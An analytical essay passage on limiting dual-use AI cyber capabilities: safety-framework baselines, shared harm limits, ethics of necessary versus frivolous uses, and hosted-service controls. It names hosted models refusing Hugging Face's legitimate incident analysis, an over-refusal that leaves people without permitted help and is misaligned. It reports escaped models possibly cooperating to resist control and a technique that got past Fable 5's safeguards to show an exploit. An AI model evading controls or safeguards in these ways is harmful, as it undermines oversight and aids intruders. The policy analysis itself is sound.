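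Even if the comparison is accurate, the company's tool might still add to the total risk, because intruders may not know about the rival's tool or may combine the two. The reasoning is weakest for the risk that developers lose control of a model, because each model can fail independently, and the total of small independent risks is nearly their sum. Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped models might exchange code and become harder to control together.

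OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer could still let it weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99% of dangerous requests and the other developer blocks 50%. OpenAI could drop to 51% and keep its promise, though 49 times as many dangerous requests would then succeed on its service. The other conditions might rule out such a large drop, but only if OpenAI correctly estimated the drop's effect on the total risk.

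Anthropic's 2024 wording had a different problem because it also covered a rival that was about to pass a threshold. Two companies with that clause could each lower their safeguards because each expected the other to release an unsafe model, even if neither had.

### Fast and slow erosion

Williams and colleagues describe two ways safeguards could decline across the industry. In a race to the bottom, one company relaxes its safeguards and the others quickly follow, so the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. In the slower "boiling frog" effect, companies take turns making small reductions that accumulate unnoticed.

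*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published by the companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, uses the term "risk creep" for the danger that small additions slowly build up. The Forum's members at the time were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, the same six companies whose frameworks Williams and colleagues identified. The Forum also warns that an irresponsible developer can change the baseline for everyone else by releasing a risky model without considering its wider effect. It describes the choice of baseline as an open question that would benefit from common practices.

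A company can also harm itself by relying on a competitor clause. Williams and colleagues point out that by introducing a safeguard, a developer shows that it recognises a risk. If it later weakens the safeguard because a rival did, it will find it harder to persuade a court that the resulting harm was unforeseeable.

### Fixing the point of comparison

The simplest remedy is to compare every release with a *fixed baseline*, the world at a set date. Some companies already do this in part. OpenAI's biological threshold measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and in 2025 Anthropic used a 2023 baseline to assess risk before accounting for safeguards.

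The tenth flaw-finder counts as enabling 500 intrusions instead of one when measured against a baseline without such tools, so a limit of 20 would stop it. The company also gains nothing by splitting its release into small updates, because the baseline stays fixed and the additions accumulate.

The main drawback is for developers who comply when others don't. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer when others use weaker safeguards, and that companies may be unable to keep to one without industry-wide standards. It adds that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, an AI tool for finding software flaws that was dangerous in 2023 might be much less dangerous if most websites later repaired their software automatically.

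A fixed baseline also doesn't limit the number of companies. If fifty providers each add 20 intrusions and these additions sum, each provider passes but the total is again 1,000.

The European transport rule known as GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", has a similar gap. It requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. Applied to AI, it would work in the opposite direction to a competitor clause, because a newcomer would have to match the safeguards of the best available products, not the worst. But the rule compares one system with another. If nine flaw-finders are on sale, a tenth that is just as safe would pass, even though in an additive market it would bring another 100 intrusions. The rule also gives little guidance on the first flaw-finder, which has no comparable product to match.

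The Frontier Model Forum mentions a related option, in which developers commit to standards at least as strict as the industry's current ones and share enough information for others to compare them. This would prevent any one company from falling below the rest, but the commitment would require less if standards had already declined across the industry.

### A limit on the total

An *absolute limit* is based on the amount of harm people are willing to tolerate, regardless of what is already available. Using one requires estimating the harm a model would add. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) attempt this for cyberattacks in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*.

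The expected yearly harm from each kind of attack is the number of attempts in a year, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage done by a success. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $1 million in damage. The expected harm is $200 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $360 million, an increase of $160 million. Adding up these differences over every kind of attack gives the total expected harm from AI.

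They then adjust the total for how the developer releases the model. Public access through a hosted service has an exposure factor of 1. Vetted access has a lower factor. Open weights can have a higher one because users can remove safeguards and build the model into their own tools.

The main estimate is that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to worldwide cybercrime damage, from a baseline of about $500 billion a year. The reference limit is $1 billion, a figure from Californian and New York law on catastrophic AI risk. To stay within that limit, the developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of the level that public access would create.

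Anterola and colleagues stress that their parameters are illustrative assumptions. Their estimate of worldwide damage ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Because the result scales with this estimate, the added harm could be from about $14 billion to $136 billion, and the permitted exposure would fall from about 7.4% to 0.7% as the harm rises. Also, the billion dollars in the Californian law refers to a single incident, whereas the calculation adds up a year of mostly small crimes.

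The calculation leaves out defenders' use of AI, which matters a great deal for a dual-use tool. About $49.65 billion of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, where Anterola and colleagues think AI defences are most mature. If defenders cancelled out all of that harm, $18.25 billion would remain, still far above the $1 billion limit. The conclusion that public access would exceed the limit is therefore much more reliable than the 1.5% figure, though it would need revisiting if AI also proved good at stopping more skilled attacks.

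Developers also need a common way to measure capability. Anterola and colleagues compare two models from April 2026 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six. OpenAI added safeguards after judging that GPT-5.5 had reached the cyber capability threshold in its framework. Anthropic's policy had no such threshold, so it required no added safeguards for Mythos Preview, although Anthropic restricted access to the model anyway. Anterola and colleagues propose a shared minimum that would require stronger safeguards once a model could complete the simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, using a fixed amount of computation. This rule would have applied to both models.

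### Dividing the limit

An absolute limit can still fail if every developer applies it separately. If ten developers each add $1 billion of harm and the harms add up, the total is $10 billion. If they instead shared a single $1 billion limit equally, each could add only $100 million. On the central estimate, each would then have to reduce exposure to about 0.15% of the level under public access, a tenth of what the limit would allow one developer alone.

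Suppose the ten flaw-finder providers agree to limit the total to 200 intrusions a year. If the harm is additive, each has to cut its contribution from 100 to 20. If one company ignores the agreement and still adds 100, the total rises to 280, which is bad but far below the 1,000 expected without limits. In a saturating market, one company selling without limits would enable at least 500 intrusions, however careful the other nine were. Voluntary shares can therefore reduce an additive harm considerably even if a company breaks the agreement, but limiting a saturating harm requires nearly everyone to take part.

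Companies would also have to agree on the shares. Equal shares would favour a small firm over one that serves most of the world's hospitals. If an eleventh provider enters the market, either the others reduce their shares to about 18 or the newcomer gets nothing. Trading could help with both problems, because a company with little use for its share could sell it to one that needed more without changing the total. But each company would need to know how much harm it had caused, and victims can rarely tell whose tool an intruder used. So the shares would probably have to cover something easier to count, such as the number of unvetted accounts or the number of programs they may scan.

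An agreement between competitors to restrict what they sell can also conflict with competition law, so a government might have to set each company's share of the total limit. This is another reason to accept Kahn's view that contributors to this kind of harm should work toward a common institution.

### Slowing the increase

A *rate limit* controls how fast the total grows. It works only if it covers the whole industry. If the limit is 10% a year and ten developers each release monthly, each release can add only about 0.08%, less than a tenth of the 1% in the earlier example. Slower growth gives defenders time to repair flaws and gives everyone time to notice a mistake. But a rate limit doesn't set a maximum, so at 10% a year, 1,000 intrusions become about 2,590 after ten years.

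Anterola and colleagues propose a rate threshold for a different danger, AI that speeds up AI research. It would apply when a company's models improved at five times the normal rate for at least three months. The researchers measure improvement with a composite score from many tests and take the normal rate, about 16.4 points a year, from a past period. Anthropic's score rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, or about 43.6 points a year. That was about 2.7 times the normal rate, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold.

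Two details of this proposal would also help with other rate limits. It measures progress over at least three months, so a company can't avoid the limit by releasing smaller improvements more often. It also keeps the normal rate fixed. If each year's limit were instead five times the previous year's rate, the rate of progress could double every year without ever reaching the limit, and after three years progress would be eight times as fast as at the start.

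### Limits that a company can rewrite

A developer's own framework is easier to adopt than a shared limit, but the developer can change it. Anterola and colleagues point out that California's law penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, not for missing a shared minimum. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days.

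Meta made one such change in April 2026. For models with a "high" risk, it replaced the instruction "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". The earlier framework also called for reducing the risk to a moderate level. Meta still rules out external deployment unless it has strong evidence that the safeguards withstand attack and bring the risk down to moderate or lower, so the two versions differ less than their wording suggests. Zhu classifies the change as a weakening that also strengthens the commitment in some respects. Meta disclosed it in its record of changes.

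Many other changes are harder to find. Zhu traced twelve revisions by seven developers and found 306 significant changes to existing commitments. About 75% of them weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The developers published some account of their changes for eight of the revisions. Zhu found that, with new commitments also counted, these accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the significant changes and gave no sign of 30%. The accounts were more likely to omit changes that weakened commitments than changes that strengthened them, though Zhu does not claim that the companies intended this.

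These figures depend partly on judgement. Zhu made the final decisions with help from Anthropic's Claude models, and no second person coded the changes independently. When other Claude models repeated part of the work, their results agreed closely on which commitments had weakened but less closely on which changes the companies had announced.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every significant change to their frameworks and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would make it easier to compare the frameworks themselves with a fixed baseline. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause or delay its work whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In 2024 it promised instead to act promptly to reduce the interim risk if a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could immediately provide. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account.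 The 2025 version still contained a narrower duty to pause training, but version 3.0 made delay depend on Anthropic's lead. A reader who compares each version only with the previous one will see a smaller change than one who compares it with the 2023 version.

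## Weighing how useful and how necessary a use is

If the ten providers agreed to allow no more than 200 extra intrusions a year, they would still have to decide whose use of the flaw-finding tool deserves part of that allowance. Honest customers also add to the harm, because intruders steal their accounts and use their leaked findings. Suppose each honest customer's account adds an expected 0.02 intrusions a year, or one for every 50 accounts. A hospital checking its network then adds the same number of intrusions as a hobbyist who takes programs apart for fun, but most people would still cut off the hobbyist first.

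### Necessities and luxuries

The best-known defence of that preference is the philosopher Henry Shue's *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993). Shue objected to proposals to cut greenhouse gases wherever cutting cost least, because they ignored whether the emissions met vital needs or were frivolous. In a line quoted in a Prindle Institute article, he calls it inequitable to ask some people "to surrender necessities so that other people can retain luxuries".

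Shue was mainly worried about markets. He writes in his later paper *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition* that he drew the distinction to protect people who could afford only fossil fuels, since cap-and-trade schemes might have priced them out of energy altogether. Charging a high price for the flaw-finder, or letting providers trade their shares of a total limit, would similarly direct the tool to whoever pays most, so a bank could outbid a rural hospital that needed it more. Anthropic's credits for defenders are one way to reduce this problem.

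Shue (1994) points out in *After You* that if the world's total emissions must stop growing while the poorest people's emissions grow, the rich have to cut theirs by at least as much. The same holds for the tool. If the providers reserve 100 of their 200 intrusions for the risk from honest customers, they have room for 5,000 accounts. Once the programme is full, 500 more hospitals can join only if 500 other customers leave or everyone uses the tool more safely.

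What counts as a necessity is often unclear. Burkett (2026) says in *On Cruise Ships and Vital Needs* that people's climate duties depend on which needs are vital. People need food, but not the food they eat after they are full. An intercontinental flight to a brother's wedding is a luxury if only survival and health are vital, but perhaps a necessity if everyone is entitled to a minimally decent life. Driving a child to school in a large car when there is a bus is neither essential nor purely for pleasure. Such cases suggest a scale from essential to frivolous, and many uses of the flaw-finder fall in the middle, such as when a student is learning a trade or a volunteer is maintaining a free program that nobody pays to secure.

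Hormio (2017), in *Marginal participation, complicity, and agnotology*, looks at how people live rather than at each purchase, which leaves fewer hard cases. She limits the direct duty to the luxury emissions of fairly wealthy people, and only to cases where they can avoid adding to the risk of serious harm without significant sacrifice.

A more basic objection is that carbon dioxide from a stove does the same damage as carbon dioxide from a sports car. Vance (2021), in *Justifying Subsistence Emissions*, asks how need could excuse one and not the other. Some philosophers compare subsistence emissions to self-defence, but he replies that self-defence involves harming whoever poses the threat, and the people who will suffer from climate change do not threaten someone cooking dinner.

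Vance thinks another case is a closer analogy. Two people are sealed in a room, and one suddenly becomes terminally ill. She can make a cure, but making it releases a gas that will kill the other person. Most people would say she mustn't make it, even to save her own life and even though she doesn't intend to kill anyone. Vance concludes that if one person's emissions harm others, even cooking is wrong. He avoids this result by denying that they do, and he condemns luxury emissions on other grounds.

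The cure is a poor analogy for cooking, because it is certain to kill a particular person, while one dinner adds at most a minute risk. Vance disputes that subsistence does only a little harm, citing the philosopher John Nolt's estimate of the harm the average American's emissions cause. Cullity (2019), in *Climate harms*, reports the estimate as serious harm or death for two people, and objects that it assumes without argument how many people climate change will hurt. The estimate also covers all of a person's emissions, including those from luxuries, so it is weak evidence of the harm cooking does.

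But Vance is right that need doesn't make harm disappear. *The limit of climate justice* argues that any exemption for subsistence must now take into account the climate harm subsistence causes, though it still defends an exemption for people below a minimum standard of living. Similarly, the hospital's account should count for 0.02 intrusions like any other account, even if the hospital has the first claim on the allowance.

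A hospital that is allowed to use a risky tool may also owe others something in return. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who survives a blizzard by breaking a window to get into a stranger's locked cabin. The hiker did nothing wrong but should still pay for the window. The hospital could likewise have a duty, for example, to guard its account carefully and to report the flaws it finds so that other users of the same software can repair them.

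### Benefit without necessity, and the reverse

A provider should judge the benefit and the necessity of a use separately, though calling a use a necessity combines them. *Benefit* is how much good the use does. *Necessity* is whether the user needs this tool to get that good or could get it with less risk.

Suppose the full flaw-finder would prevent 0.5 intrusions a year at the hospital. An ordinary scanner, which checks only for publicly known flaws, would prevent only 0.1 because the hospital runs old and unusual equipment. If the scanner adds no risk, switching the hospital to it would allow 0.4 more intrusions a year there and prevent only 0.02 against other people, so the hospital should have the full tool.

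An online shop that runs standard software might also prevent 0.5 intrusions with the full tool, but 0.49 with the scanner. The shop benefits as much from the full tool as the hospital does, but needs it far less. Switching to the scanner would prevent 0.01 fewer intrusions but remove 0.02 from the total, so the shop should switch.

A use can also be necessary for a small benefit. A collector might want to run her own programs on a games console whose maker has gone out of business, and only the flaw-finder can unlock it. Without the flaw-finder, she would lose only an enjoyable weekend.

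The general comparison is between what the user loses by switching to a substitute and what everyone else gains. If the tool has benefit B and risk R, and the substitute has benefit B′ and risk R′, a provider has a reason to refuse the tool when B − B′ is smaller than R − R′. Giving up the activity counts as a substitute with no benefit and no risk.

Cutting the riskiest uses first could also cut necessary ones. Ian Gough found that in British household spending, almost all necessities were high in carbon, while most luxuries were below average. Similarly, a hospital may need an AI tool to produce a working software attack, its most dangerous output, to persuade a manufacturer that an infusion pump is unsafe, while a curious hobbyist might be satisfied with a description of the flaw.

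How necessary a use is also changes over time, and often someone could have changed it sooner. Shue argued in 1994 that people faced a painful choice between economic growth and lower emissions only because they had not invested enough in other sources of energy. By the time of his later paper, clean energy could be made as affordable as fossil fuel. Similarly, a provider that builds a safer version of its tool can reduce how many customers need the dangerous one.

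### Rules for other shared hazards

Regulators of other hazards have turned these ideas into rules, three of which are useful here.

The strictest test comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out substances that destroy the ozone layer. Its members adopted UNEP's *Decision IV/25* in 1992 to settle which uses could continue after a phase-out. A use is "essential" only if it is necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, which includes cultural and intellectual life. There must also be no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. A use that fails either condition is banned, however little of the substance it involves.

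An essential use can continue, but it has to be reduced. Members may allow production for it if users have taken all economically feasible steps to minimise the use and its emissions, and if existing or recycled stocks are insufficient. A technical panel reviews each request and considers how to make alternatives available as soon as possible. It also checks whether past exceptions are still essential. Asthma inhalers that used the controlled gases as propellants qualified for years. But in 2013, when deciding on requests for 2014, members noted that such an inhaler does not qualify once acceptable substitutes exist.

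Radiation protection applies three tests in sequence. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), a body of experts, recommends them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases safety standards on them. The first test is *justification*: an activity must do more good than harm overall. According to IAEA's *Justification of Practices Including Non Medical Human Imaging*, governments must ensure that only justified practices are authorised. The second is *optimisation*: exposures must be kept as low as reasonably achievable, given economic and social circumstances. ICRP (2007) applies it to every exposure situation, within restrictions on the dose to any one person. The third test is *dose limits*, which cap the total a person may receive from regulated sources. The limit for a member of the public is one millisievert a year, less than half of what people receive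 on average from nature.

A use that fails the first test is banned, however small the dose. The IAEA deems frivolous uses of radiation in toys and jewellery unjustified, along with X-raying people for art or publicity. A company cannot avoid the ban by showing that its glowing toy gives a child almost no radiation. Regulators exempt some sources from control, but the IAEA's *Application of the Concept of Exemption* reserves this for justified practices. The ICRP explains that dose limits apply to the sum of exposures from justified practices, so staying within them cannot make up for failing the first test. When a use is justified and doses are within the limit, the rule requires only that the doses be reduced.

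The limits don't apply to patients receiving medical care, who bear the risk but also get the treatment. ICRP's *Radiological Protection in Medicine* (2007) explains that limits would often do more harm than good, since a very sick person may need a large dose.

British safety law permits risky work by default but requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal interpreted that phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after an unsupported stretch of mine roadway collapsed and killed a miner. It held that an employer must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Engineers call a risk that meets this standard "as low as reasonably practicable".

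Suppose a provider could prevent ten intrusions a year, each costing victims £50,000, by removing the tool's ability to write attacks. Victims would save £500,000 a year. If the change cost the provider £600,000 a year, an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would reject it, but the British test would probably require it. The test would not require the change if it cost £20 million a year. Regulators have not set a number at which disproportion becomes gross.

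The British system also has an intolerable region. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from the Health and Safety Executive, sets the boundary at a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose a risk in society's interest. Above these levels, an activity must become safer or stop, whatever its benefits, barring exceptional circumstances. Below about one in a million a year, inspectors rarely ask for further safety measures. The document has a separate guideline for large accidents, because each person's risk can look negligible when the total risk is spread over a large population. It treats an accident that could kill 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

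That guideline matters for biological risks. If one account had a one-in-a-million chance each year of helping to cause an epidemic that killed 100 million people, it would add 100 expected deaths a year. Hardly any use would be beneficial enough to justify that.

### Small pleasures and a death

Suppose 5,000 hobbyists use the flaw-finder, so their accounts add 100 intrusions a year, and one in a hundred of these disrupts a hospital so badly that a patient dies. The hobby then leads to about one death a year, though each hobbyist adds only a 1 in 5,000 chance of a death.

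If benefits add up, some number of pleasant weekends must outweigh the death. In *Comparing Harms* (1997), the philosopher Alastair Norcross thinks people are already committed to something like this. A lower national speed limit would save lives but make travel less convenient, and few people believe governments are obliged to impose one. So most people seem to accept that enough convenience can outweigh some deaths.

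An important difference between driving and the hobby is that most people endangered by fast traffic also travel by road, while a patient in intensive care gains nothing from somebody else's games console. YES! Magazine's *What Climate Justice Looks Like* goes further and rejects the idea that benefits to some people can outweigh severe harm to others. Taken literally, that would also rule out the hospital's use, since a stolen hospital account could lead to a stranger's death too.

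Contractualists, who, like Kahn, look for principles that nobody could reasonably reject, have a more precise answer. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon describes Jones, a technician trapped under equipment at a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon says the station must rescue Jones at once, because each viewer can complain only of missing part of a match and cannot add other viewers' complaints to her own. Comparing people one at a time seems to settle the matter against the hobbyists, because losing a hobby is a much weaker complaint than losing a life.

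Before the tool's release, however, nobody knows who will die. If the provider must weigh the complaint of whoever eventually does, it has to refuse the hobbyists. By the same reasoning, delivery vans would have to stop, since they are also certain to kill somebody. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), therefore compares people's prospects in advance. If 50 million people share the risk equally, each faces a 1 in 50 million chance of death a year, which gives them only a very weak complaint.

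Comparing people's prospects in advance gives reasonable answers for vans, but it leaves two problems. First, the risk may fall mainly on a small group. If only the 100,000 patients of hospitals with outdated systems are exposed, each faces a 1 in 100,000 risk and has a much stronger complaint, especially as they get nothing in return. Second, many acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. If providers allowed 10,000 uses as risky as this hobby, each of the 50 million people would face a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of death, which is over the British limit for the public. A contractualist who accepts small risks one at a time therefore needs a limit on the total as well, as radiation regulators have.

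Other philosophers take a middle position. In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve lets many smaller claims add up against a large one only if each is serious enough to be relevant to it. On this view, many people's permanent injuries might together outweigh a death, but many people's pleasant weekends could not. This position fits the hobby better than either extreme, though somebody still has to decide how serious a claim must be to count.

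Cullity asks whether a person could justify imposing a risk by what it saves them. He estimates that his own lifetime emissions carry an expected harm of about a quarter of a death and 290 serious effects on people, such as losing much of their livelihood. He could offset them for about $500 a year, and saving that much apparently could not justify dumping toxic waste that carried the same risk. But he finds it unclear how well this argument supports a duty to offset, and he prefers an argument based on what emitters do together. Two points from the first argument carry over to AI. The reason for accepting a risk has to be compared with what would be lost by reducing it, so if hobbyists would enjoy a safer version almost as much, their enjoyment can't justify the dangerous one. Cullity also says that someone who creates a threat can't discount it on the grounds that others may avert it, so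 a provider can't ignore a flaw's danger merely because the victims might have repaired it in time.

### A hospital, a hobbyist and a firm with a substitute

The table applies the three rules to the hospital, a hobbyist and the online shop, assuming that each account adds the same 0.02 intrusions.

| User | Essential-use rule | Radiation sequence | British test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with old equipment | Allow, minimise the risk, and review when a safer tool appears | Justified, so reduce the risk | Allow, with every precaution that isn't grossly disproportionate |
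| Hobbyist | Ban, unless the use has enough cultural or intellectual value | Ban if the use is frivolous, otherwise reduce | Allow, with the same duty to take precautions |
| Online shop with a good scanner | Ban, because a substitute exists | Justified by its benefit, but optimisation favours the scanner | Require the scanner unless switching costs far too much |

All three rules let the hospital continue. It should get a generous allowance but have strict duties to protect its account, because its patients gain from the tool while the risk from a stolen account falls mostly on strangers. For the same reason, comparing the hospital to a patient only partly supports exempting it from any limit on use.

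The rules differ most over the hobbyist, largely because they place the burden of proof differently. The treaty requires a user to show that a use is essential, whereas the British test lets people do as they like if the risk is tolerable. When the risk is ordinary intrusions, a complete ban seems excessive if the provider can make the hobby safer, for example by letting hobbyists use the tool only on practice programs that contain deliberate flaws. If that removed 95% of the risk, the 5,000 accounts would add 5 intrusions a year instead of 100, and hobbyists would keep most of the fun. The games collector couldn't use the tool on her console, which isn't a practice program, but her interest is too small to outweigh the risk.

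The shop is the easiest user to move to an alternative, even though its use does a lot of good. But the treaty's rule requires the alternative to be "economically feasible", so a scanner that cost more than the shop earned would not qualify. A provider could remove that excuse by including a basic scanner in its service for free.

The essential-use rule makes more sense when almost any total is too high, as it was for ozone. The radiation sequence is a better model for a steady and roughly additive harm such as these intrusions, because it involves deciding whether a use justifies any risk at all, then reducing that risk, and also limiting the total.

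### Uses that nobody can sort in advance

All these rules depend on somebody being able to tell one use from another. Under the Montreal Protocol, a country had to submit its request six or nine months before the meeting that decided it. The panel then looked at the substance, the quantity and how long the need would last. By contrast, a hosted model may receive thousands of requests a minute. A hospital, a hobbyist and an intruder can each paste in the same code and ask what is wrong with it, and all three have a reason to describe their purpose as vital. A single account can also be used for more than one purpose, for example if the hospital's engineer uses it for a hobby at night.

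People also can't always know beforehand how much good a use will do. A panel looking for essential uses would probably have turned down Otto, the reporter who found a critical WordPress flaw without knowing how to code. Banning everything that looks frivolous would prevent some discoveries like this one.

A provider should judge each ability of a general-purpose model separately, by asking what benefit and what harm would disappear if it removed that ability. If it judges the model as a whole, and the model's translation and tutoring do enormous good, the model will pass a justification test even if its ability to write attack code does far more harm than good. Separating abilities can be hard, though, because a model that is good at repairing programs is usually good at finding their flaws too, and the provider may be unable to remove one ability without weakening the other.

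Without reliable labels, a provider has to make one decision for a mixed group. Suppose some of its unidentified customers need the full tool as much as the hospital does, and would each prevent 0.4 fewer intrusions without it, while the rest would lose little that matters. If each account adds 0.02 intrusions, the full tool does more good than harm only if more than 5% of the group need it that much. Intruders who open accounts themselves raise that threshold. If they bring the average to 0.1 added intrusions per account, more than 25% of the customers would have to need the full tool as much as the hospital does.

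## Limiting a dual-use capability in a hosted service

As long as the flaw-finder runs on the provider's own computers, the provider can limit it without withholding it entirely, even if it can't tell a hospital from an intruder. It can offer a weaker version, offer the full version to fewer people, or monitor how customers use it.

### A rule for comparing limits

Let *b* be the benefit of an unrestricted release and *h* its harm. A limit keeps a share *s* of the benefit and leaves a share *r* of the harm. The provider compares three results and picks the highest:

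- offering freely gives b − h
- limiting gives s × b − r × h
- withholding gives 0

The first provider's tool prevents 300 intrusions a year and enables 500, so offering it freely results in a net 200 more intrusions. Suppose a limit keeps 80% of the benefit and leaves 10% of the harm. The limited tool would prevent 240 intrusions and enable 50, for a net reduction of 190. Withholding the tool would prevent none and enable none, so the provider should limit it. A limit can also be worthwhile for a tool that already does more good than harm. If the tool prevented 600 intrusions instead of 300, offering it freely would give a net reduction of 100, and the same limit would increase that to 430.

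Both b and h measure only what this provider adds beyond what its rivals would supply anyway. An intruder who is refused and then succeeds with a rival's tool therefore doesn't count towards r, because he would also have succeeded with that tool if this provider had withheld its own.

The result depends heavily on r, the share of the harm that remains under the limit. If r is 30% instead of 10%, limiting gives only +90. At 48% it gives zero, and at 60% it gives −60, so withholding is better. Above 88%, the limit is worse than no limit because it blocks more repairs than intrusions. Limiting beats withholding when r is less than s × b ÷ h. If the harm were a hundred times larger, at 50,000, r would have to be below about 0.5%, and a filter that stopped 90% of the harm would be far too weak.

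### Why the remaining harm is hard to measure

A provider can estimate s by running a sample of ordinary work with and without the limit, and customers who meet needless refusals often complain. Estimating r is harder because r depends on people who try not to be noticed, and an intruder who gets past a filter looks like a customer with no complaints.

Developers can test what proportion of harmful requests a filter blocks, but they can't calculate r from that alone. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of such requests, and the other 10% come from skilled intruders who cause 60% of the harm. Then r is 0.6, and the limit does more harm than good. Persistence has a similar effect. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, an intruder who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

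Evading a filter can also matter less than it seems. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public, a model as capable as Mythos Preview but with added safeguards. Anthropic later announced that the US government had ordered all access to it suspended. *Redeploying Fable 5* describes the company's review of a report of a technique that got the model to find flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. According to Anthropic, many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the technique added almost no harm. But Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, which took two weeks of work with the government and other companies.

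Estimates of r can also change quickly. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop safeguards robust enough for a general release of such capabilities. A week later it released Fable 5 and described the new safeguards as robust enough. The company may have just finished work that was already well advanced, but its customers had no simple way to check.

### Partial answers

The mildest limit changes what an answer contains. OpenAI used to train its models to judge whether a request was acceptable and then either answer fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this approach failing. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a request for technical details of igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance when it read like an engineering problem, but refused a blunter request for the same details.

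Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI propose *safe completions*, a training method that judges the safety of the model's answer instead of the user's apparent intent. The model learns to choose among a direct answer, a general answer without usable detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something safer. During training, automated graders give each answer one score for safety and one for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two. Detailed instructions for doing serious harm score 0 for safety, so they get no reward however helpful they are. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward because it helps little. An overview that scores, say, 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness gets a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it.

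The researchers tested the method on about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users on sensitive subjects. They compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. The version trained with safe completions was safer on dual-use requests and about equally safe on harmless and malicious ones, and its safe answers were more helpful. They also compared GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained with safe completions, with the older o3. GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. On 620 requests about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of GPT-5's answers to questions about wrongdoing as safe, compared with 85% of o3's.

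These results are better evidence about s than about r. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides its safety training. The helpfulness scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark by definition, so a model gains points by adding advice to its refusals. In the controlled comparison, the new version did slightly worse on malicious requests about wrongdoing, though the researchers think its mistakes were less severe. The requests also came from ordinary traffic, so the results don't measure how much a determined intruder could extract.

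A more cautious variant refuses the same requests as before. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method of this kind, which changes only the refusals themselves by adding an explanation and a constructive alternative.

Partial answers stop a novice from getting complete instructions, but an intruder can split a forbidden task into pieces that each look harmless. A provider that reviews answers one at a time will miss this, because the forbidden task is recognizable only across a series of requests.

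For honest users, the main danger is an incomplete answer that looks complete. If the flaw-finder silently skips the most dangerous flaws, a hospital's engineer may conclude that there are none. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says that a model that limits its help should make that clear instead of implying that the weaker answer is its best.

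Another way to give partial help is to pass risky requests to a weaker model. Fable 5 does this with certain requests about computer security, biology and chemistry, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.8 because its filters detected the tasks and passed them to that model. Users still get an answer, and if the filters work, attackers gain little that they couldn't already get from the older model. The filters also catch some harmless requests, and Anthropic says in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that it is working to reduce these false alarms.

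### Refusing certain tasks

Some tasks have no version that is both useful and safe. Cycode, a security company with special access to Claude, reports that Anthropic blocks all customers from using it for cyber tasks with almost no defensive use, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. Anthropic also blocks tasks with clear defensive uses, such as exploiting a flaw, by default, but allows them for vetted customers.

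Refusing a task mainly stops people who can't do it themselves. It also hinders honest users whose work resembles an attack, as Hugging Face found when hosted models refused to help it investigate the July 2026 intrusion. The company wanted AI models to reconstruct the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that this meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The models that refused were Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own machines. The company finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, and the attacker's data never left its systems.

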